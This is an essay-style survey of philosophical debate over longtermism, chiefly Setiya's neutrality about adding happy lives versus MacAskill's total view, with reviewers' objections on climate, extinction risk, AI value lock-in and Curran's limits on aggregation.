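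She has since written about this in "Longtermism and Neutrality about More Lives", a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad. A student's response, *Neutrality about Longtermism and Danaë's Additions*, quotes her statement of the view that the absence of a "bearer of welfare" is neither better nor worse than the existence of one with positive welfare. According to the response, she contrasts this unlimited neutrality with a moderate version, in which the neutral range ends not far above zero. If future lives went well enough, the moderate version would count adding them as an improvement. It would then avoid the result about peace and extinction, but it would also give MacAskill most of what he wants.

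### The human story

A few months after the review, Setiya suggested a different reason to care about extinction. Long Now Boston's *Longtermism at the Crossroads* (2022) reports a talk from that December in which he proposed that we should care about "the continuation of the human story", and that the size of the population does not matter in itself. He said survival alone would not be enough because we have "unfinished business", and mentioned injustice, ignorance, untapped creativity and our inhibited capacity for love.

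Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon. Extinction seems special because nobody would outlive those who die. Some philosophers say extinction matters because of the flourishing lives that would be lost. A familiar alternative is to care about humanity continuing without wanting as many humans as possible.

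The suggestion fits Setiya's review, which denied that extra lives improve the world "all by themselves" but not that they could improve it by carrying on something valuable. The suggestion also gives him an answer to the replacement argument. If the human story matters, replacement differs from extinction not only by adding some good lives but also by continuing that story. The two therefore need not be on a par, and peace can be better than extinction after all.

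Setiya's appeal to our unfinished business answers the barren-rock charge only in part. If the rock is the Earth after our extinction, he can say that utopia would be better because extinction would leave that business unfinished. But suppose the choice is between a distant planet that stays lifeless and one where flourishing people, with no connection to us, come into existence. Neither planet would continue anything we began, so neutrality still implies that the inhabited one is no better. City Journal asks how adding something good, with nothing bad attached, could fail to be an improvement. Setiya's remarks about welcoming people once they are born explain how we could be glad of the inhabitants afterwards, but many readers will think the inhabited planet was the better prospect even before anyone lived there.

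The value of continuing humanity's story also has to be weighed against other values. If ending the story would be bad enough, extinction could be much worse than the death of 99 percent of people, as Parfit thought, though for a different reason. Setiya can resist this conclusion by giving the story limited weight. The story's value doesn't grow with each additional life, so it gives no reason to want a civilisation of trillions. A small population that kept working on justice and knowledge might continue the story as well as a large one.

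It also doesn't remove greediness from comparisons in which humanity survives either way. Humanity survives after world peace and, if the survivors recover, after the 99 percent disaster. But peace would probably lead to a different number of future people. If it led to more of them, adding their lives, though neutral, could offset the benefit of preventing nearly 8 billion deaths. Setiya could not then say that peace was better than the disaster, even though he thinks many people would find the difference between those two outcomes larger than the difference between the disaster and extinction.

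## Practical priorities and what other reviewers objected to

If only people now alive count, the one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk in Setiya's opening example would save about 8,000 lives in expectation, far fewer than the million lives he compares it with. The cut would have to be 125 times as large, or about 0.0125 percentage points, to equal a million lives.

But 0.0125 percentage points is still small. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that an engineered pandemic will kill everyone in the next few decades, and a $10 billion programme of vaccines and protective equipment would reduce that chance to 0.9 percent. The programme would save an expected 8 million lives among people already living, at $1,250 each. People can approve of that without a theory about future generations. If the same money reduced the chance by only 0.0001 percentage points, each life would cost $1.25 million,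 and the money could probably save more people elsewhere. So a neutralist's support for such work depends on how big the risk is and how much the work can reduce it.

Leaving out future people also changes which disasters look worst. If a pandemic or nuclear war would kill a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, cutting its probability by one percentage point saves as many expected lives as cutting the risk of extinction by a tenth of a point. A total utilitarian would usually care far more about extinction, but a neutralist has much less reason to concentrate on it.

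These figures leave out new lives, which parity doesn't strictly allow. Neutrality is greedy, meaning that added lives can cancel a gain to the living, and Setiya would need to solve that problem before relying on the figures.

### Quality instead of length

In his book, MacAskill acknowledges that someone who accepts neutrality might consider a good future "much more important than ensuring our future is long". Such a person would still want to prevent extinction for the sake of people alive today, and perhaps for the art and science it would cut short.

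One way to improve the quality of the future is to prevent "value lock-in", an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. According to Prospect's review, MacAskill thinks the present generation has a special opportunity to do this because ideas now travel quickly between distant societies. They could not do so between Rome and Han China, and they may stop doing so if people spread out across space. Setiya can support this work. If billions of people will live under some set of values, it is better that those values are not cruel, whether or not it is good to create more people.

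Jack Malde, who blogs about economics and effective altruism, made this reply to Plant, who had called neutrality "a severe challenge to longtermism". Malde objected that longtermists could still work on climate change, better institutions and AI safety. Plant answered that he had claimed only that neutrality would weaken the case for longtermism. He added that longtermists mainly want to prevent extinction so that many happy generations can exist. Malde pointed to catastrophes that leave people alive, such as an authoritarian state using powerful AI to control the world. He accepted that neutrality would shift some resources away from threats that matter mainly because they could end humanity.

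Malde is right about longtermism as the book defines it, since improving the quality of the far future is one way of influencing it. But Plant is right about what the movement was doing. In her review for the magazine Asterisk, also titled *What We Owe The Future*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that most effective altruists think preventing extinction is the most important longtermist work.

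Plant also doubts that we can improve future people's lives. If a policy leads to Bob being born instead of Angela, it has not improved life for either of them. Malde replied that the same reasoning would excuse burying landmines set to explode in 200 years, as long as burying them also changed who was born. Setiya can't use Plant's objection, because his answer to the migraine argument assumes that the outcome is better when a better-off child is born, even if it is a different child.

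In *Better Futures*, MacAskill uses numbers to argue for improving the quality of the future. He supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving this century, and that the future, if we survive, will be 10 percent as good as the best feasible one. Removing the whole risk would add a 20 percent chance of that future, a gain of 2 percent of the best future's value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 72 percent, 36 times as much.

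A neutralist can't simply adopt that ratio, because population size is one reason to expect a future only 10 percent as good as it could be. In *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion free and happy people. They also consider views on which value grows in proportion to the resources a civilisation uses. On those views, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value, because it would leave about 20 billion other galaxies unused. This applies the case for a big civilisation on a far larger scale.

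Other parts of the essay don't depend on population size. A rich and peaceful society could still mistreat digital minds, tolerate suffering or lock in its values before thinking them through. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that such factors multiply, so that one bad failure spoils the whole future. If five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, each averages 0.5, but their product averages only about 0.03. A neutralist can accept this reasoning when comparing futures with the same number of people.

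The essay's formal argument also assumes that, of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. This assumption, described in a footnote as "very substantive", excludes parity. The argument's scale runs from 0 for extinction to 1 for the best feasible future. If Steele is right that unlimited neutrality puts extinction on a par even with an excellent future, Setiya cannot use that scale. He could still agree that some long futures are much better than others, but not that quality matters 36 times as much as survival.

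### Nuclear war and fifteen degrees of warming

Setiya can share many of MacAskill's practical aims, but he says of MacAskill that "what is most alarming in his approach is how little he is alarmed". In 2022 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of the danger of global catastrophe, stood at 100 seconds to midnight, the closest it had been until then. Setiya contrasts this with a study MacAskill commissioned, which was optimistic about a war that would kill 99 percent of people.

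This disagreement comes partly from their ethics, because a total utilitarian who expects the survivors to repopulate the Earth has less reason for alarm. But people who share MacAskill's ethics made the same complaint. Piper says most longtermists are scared, and finds the absence of fear from the book "glaring". MacAskill recommends work on preventing wars and limiting climate change, so the complaint is more about his estimate of the danger than about his advice.

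MacAskill's "best guess" is that global agriculture would survive fifteen degrees of warming, because the heat would not be lethal to crops in most regions. Crary (2023) calls his confidence "chillingly casual" in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*. Torres (2022) also attacks the guess in *What "longtermism" gets wrong about climate change*, an article for the Bulletin, and adds that MacAskill found it hard to see how even seven to ten degrees could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation.

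As evidence against MacAskill, Setiya says that the last time the Earth was six degrees warmer than in preindustrial times was 251 million years ago, during the end-Permian extinction, which wiped out more than 90 percent of species. He also cites the environmental journalist Mark Lynas, who writes in *Our Final Warning* (2020) that six degrees of warming would starve the oceans of oxygen and release enough methane to risk roving firestorms.

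Lynas is a weak authority for this. *A review of Our Final Warning*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, checks several of his claims against the research he cites. Lynas wrote that four degrees of warming on top of a severe drought could destroy the entire American harvest of several crops. In the study he was describing, three degrees of extra warming raised maize losses from 30 to 60 percent and left wheat losses at about 30 percent. The scientists who did the study told the reviewer that Lynas had misread it.

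The same review undermines Setiya's comparison with the Permian. Temperatures then first rose by about six degrees, but many of the horrors Lynas describes came later, when the planet was at least seventeen degrees warmer than in preindustrial times. The Earth was again about seventeen degrees warmer some 56 million years ago, and the only known extinctions were among single-celled organisms on the deep-sea floor.

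This only partly helps MacAskill. If the worst of the Permian happened at seventeen degrees, it is poor evidence about six degrees but more relevant to his figure of fifteen. The survival of wild plants and animals in a hot world also does not show that farms could feed billions of people.

A reader commenting under Torres's article raises a more basic problem. The reader says MacAskill's own source gives a lethal temperature for crops of about 45 to 47°C, but also reports that heat of 30 to 34°C at flowering time can destroy almost the whole yield. If the commenter has read the source correctly, a maize plant can survive the heat and still produce almost no food, so MacAskill's point about lethal limits doesn't support his conclusion about agriculture. His defenders note that he was discussing an unlikely worst case in which humanity burns all the fossil fuels it can recover. That makes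 the scenario less pressing, but it doesn't answer the objection.

Longtermists have a better reason for putting other threats first. John Halstead, who wrote the report *Climate change and longtermism* as part of the research for MacAskill's book, calls climate change one of the world's most important problems but thinks engineered viruses, AI and nuclear war are more pressing because they are so neglected. A neutralist could agree with him, since his argument is about where extra effort would do the most good.

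### AI and common humanity

MacAskill worries about AI partly because it could make value lock-in possible. Piper reports that he puts the chance of humans losing control to AI this century at around 3 percent. He thinks it more likely that people will succeed in giving AI systems goals, but will choose the parochial values of their own time. On his view, it is therefore urgent to improve our values first. Piper thinks loss of control is the greater danger. If she is right, improving human values would do little good, because the AI systems would not be acting on them.

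In a line that City Journal quotes, Setiya says that morality "rests on our common humanity, which AI cannot share". He means that moral truth depends on what human beings are like, not on what they decide is right, so he can agree with MacAskill that locking in today's values might be a terrible mistake. But if moral truth depends on human nature, a society of intelligent machines might be unable to take over humanity's moral project, however well its members lived. MacAskill, by contrast, allows that the future might not be human.

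The remark does not show that engineers could never build a machine that follows human values, or that a machine's suffering would not matter. It also needs more defence than a single sentence, since many philosophers think moral truths would hold for any rational being. *Better Futures* takes a similar worry seriously. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a world in which digital beings get the vote and soon outnumber humans, and say that such a future might lose almost everything worthwhile if human values have a special importance.

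### Where the other reviewers disagreed

Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) recommended Setiya's review to readers interested in objections to the book's axiology (its account of which outcomes are better than others). Most other reviewers objected to a different part of the argument.

Plant comes closest to Setiya, but he also denies that the three premises would establish longtermism even if they were true. He points out that philosophers matter, there could be many of them, and we can make their lives go better, yet nobody concludes that helping philosophers is a key moral priority. MacAskill would have to compare the far future with other causes, such as global poverty, and Plant says he never does. Plant also thinks we already have reason to worry about pandemics, war and AI, so longtermism may change our priorities very little.

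Plant and Piper doubt MacAskill's evidence that people can shape the far future. His main example is the abolition of slavery, which he thinks might never have happened without the early abolitionists. Plant supposes, generously, that they brought it forward by 300 years. That would be a great achievement, but 300 years is short compared with the million years MacAskill considers in his book. Piper adds that the benefits to enslaved people and their children and grandchildren were enough to justify abolition.

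Piper thinks we can influence the far future, mainly by preventing extinction in the coming decades. People can make better protective equipment or monitor wastewater for new diseases, and can tell whether they have succeeded. She cares deeply about the trillions who might live, but her priorities may hold up better than MacAskill's if neutrality is right, because she thinks humanity is "likely to make an irrecoverable mistake and all die". A danger that great would justify an enormous effort for the sake of the living alone.

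Crary's main objection is political. She argues that effective altruists help people within existing institutions and neglect the injustices that keep them poor. She says that on climate, MacAskill considers clean energy, geoengineering and agreements to cut emissions, but not deeper social change. She was writing after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's biggest funders. Setiya wrote three months before the collapse and mentioned Bankman-Fried only as one of the movement's prominent billionaire supporters. The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* also connects the philosophy with Silicon Valley, and accuses MacAskill of wanting growth and technological progress "even at great cost".

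Crary also rejects the question that divides Setiya from MacAskill. She thinks it makes no sense to ask in the abstract whether creating more happy people is a moral gain, and that philosophers should "dissolve not solve" such puzzles. If she is right, Setiya's defence of neutrality is as misguided as the total view. But the question is hard to avoid, because climate policy affects how many people will live as well as how well they live. Anyone who compares its results must either give the extra lives some value or explain why they have none. Crary's complaint that MacAskill ignores social change could be correct whatever the answer to this question.

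*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, another critical review, finds in MacAskill's book the principle that more of a good thing is better, and rejects it. It objects to the idea that we should respond to anything valuable by maximising it. Setiya's objection is narrower, since he denies that extra happy lives make the world better. Someone could believe that extra happy lives do make the world better and still see no need for as many as possible.

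In *The Long Long Long Run*, the political scientist Rob Reich and his co-author Lorenzo Manuali were more concerned with how MacAskill argues. They asked whether a philosopher should compromise the logic of an argument to make it palatable to a wide audience. Plant likewise found the book "uncomfortably polemical" in places, though he called it joyful to read.

Many reviewers liked MacAskill's book. Oliver Burkeman praised it warmly in the Guardian, and Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* welcomed its case for a "morally exploratory world", which the magazine associates with free speech, free markets and religious tolerance. A reader can agree with that case without accepting the total view, because keeping society open to new moral ideas is worthwhile however many people there are.

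City Journal defends MacAskill against reviewers who, it says, find a lack of humanity in the book. It includes Setiya in this group, along with Regina Rini, who called the book "more clever than wise", and Kathleen Stock, who mocked its "logic-chopping". City Journal replies that societies have to make impersonal calculations. During the pandemic, for example, governments had to weigh children's lost learning against deaths among vulnerable people. It adds that once we know what to value, we can use mathematics to work out what to do, though we can't use it to choose our values.

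That is a good answer to anyone who objects to using numbers in ethics, but Setiya agrees with it and disputes only what MacAskill includes in the calculation. City Journal makes a better objection to Setiya when it questions how adding something good could fail to be an improvement.

### Adding up tiny chances

Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, questions adding up benefits across people. She assumes that future people have the same claims on our help as people alive today and grants that longtermist projects usually do the most expected good, but argues that choosing them may still be wrong.

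Her main example is a philanthropist, Arthur, who can either pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients or fund AI security research for a country of 100 million people. Each person in the country faces a one-in-a-million risk of dying in a single AI catastrophe, and the research would halve that risk. It would save 50 lives in expectation, 40 more than the treatment, but would improve each person's chance of survival by only one in two million.

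Curran compares this with a train full of passengers heading towards an unconscious man. A bystander can stop the train, but this will make everyone on board slightly late. Most people think she must stop it however many passengers there are, even if their delays would add up to more total harm than one death. No single passenger suffers that total, and each has only a trivial complaint to weigh against the man's life.

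Some philosophers conclude that we should compare people's claims one at a time and help whoever has the strongest. On that view, Arthur must treat the patients. Others allow claims to add up if each is strong enough to be "relevant" to the claims on the other side. Saving ten people from paralysis could then outweigh saving one from death. Preventing late arrivals could not, however many there were.

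Curran tests whether a tiny risk of death is relevant to near-certain death by imagining a man who sees a child choking across the road. If he crosses, there is a very small chance that a car will kill him. He would still be wrong not to cross, so his claim to avoid that small risk can't compete with the child's claim to be saved. Curran thinks that, likewise, no individual claim among the 100 million people can compete with the claims of the ten patients.

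A longtermist might answer that we should look at deaths rather than each person's chances. Curran agrees that this could justify choosing the research if each of the 100 million faced a separate risk, because Arthur could then confidently expect it to prevent about 50 deaths. But in the example, a catastrophe kills either everyone or nobody, so no possible outcome has 50 deaths, and the research will almost certainly make no difference. Arthur therefore can't tell the ten patients that he let them die because he expected to save 50 others.

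One objection is that Arthur should first ask how bad the possible harms are and only then discount them for their low probability. One possible death is relevant when weighed against another, so the 100 million claims would add up after all. Curran replies that this rule would make ordinary life impossible. For example, it would forbid a flight path that saved time for huge numbers of passengers if it created the slightest risk of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island.

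In Setiya's opening example, Curran's argument favours saving the million people even if creating happy lives is a great good. Each of them will die without help, while the alternative changes any one person's prospects by one in a million. But the argument also counts against the calculation that includes only the living, because that calculation reaches 8,000 lives by adding 8 billion equally tiny chances. A neutralist who relies on Curran's argument can't use such sums to defend small reductions in the risk of a pandemic.

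Curran's argument is weaker against larger changes in risk. A project that cut the chance of extinction by five percentage points would cut every living person's chance of dying that way by the same amount, which is hard to dismiss as irrelevant. She also makes an exception for projects that are likely to succeed, such as leaving money in trust, and allows that future people might have stronger claims if we expect them to be very badly off.

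She admits that some readers will take her conclusion as a reason to reject limits on aggregation, since those limits also seem to rule out much of what governments do to prevent natural disasters. She thinks a plausible moral theory should require saving the man on the track and at least permit work on catastrophic risks, but suspects that no theory can consistently do both.
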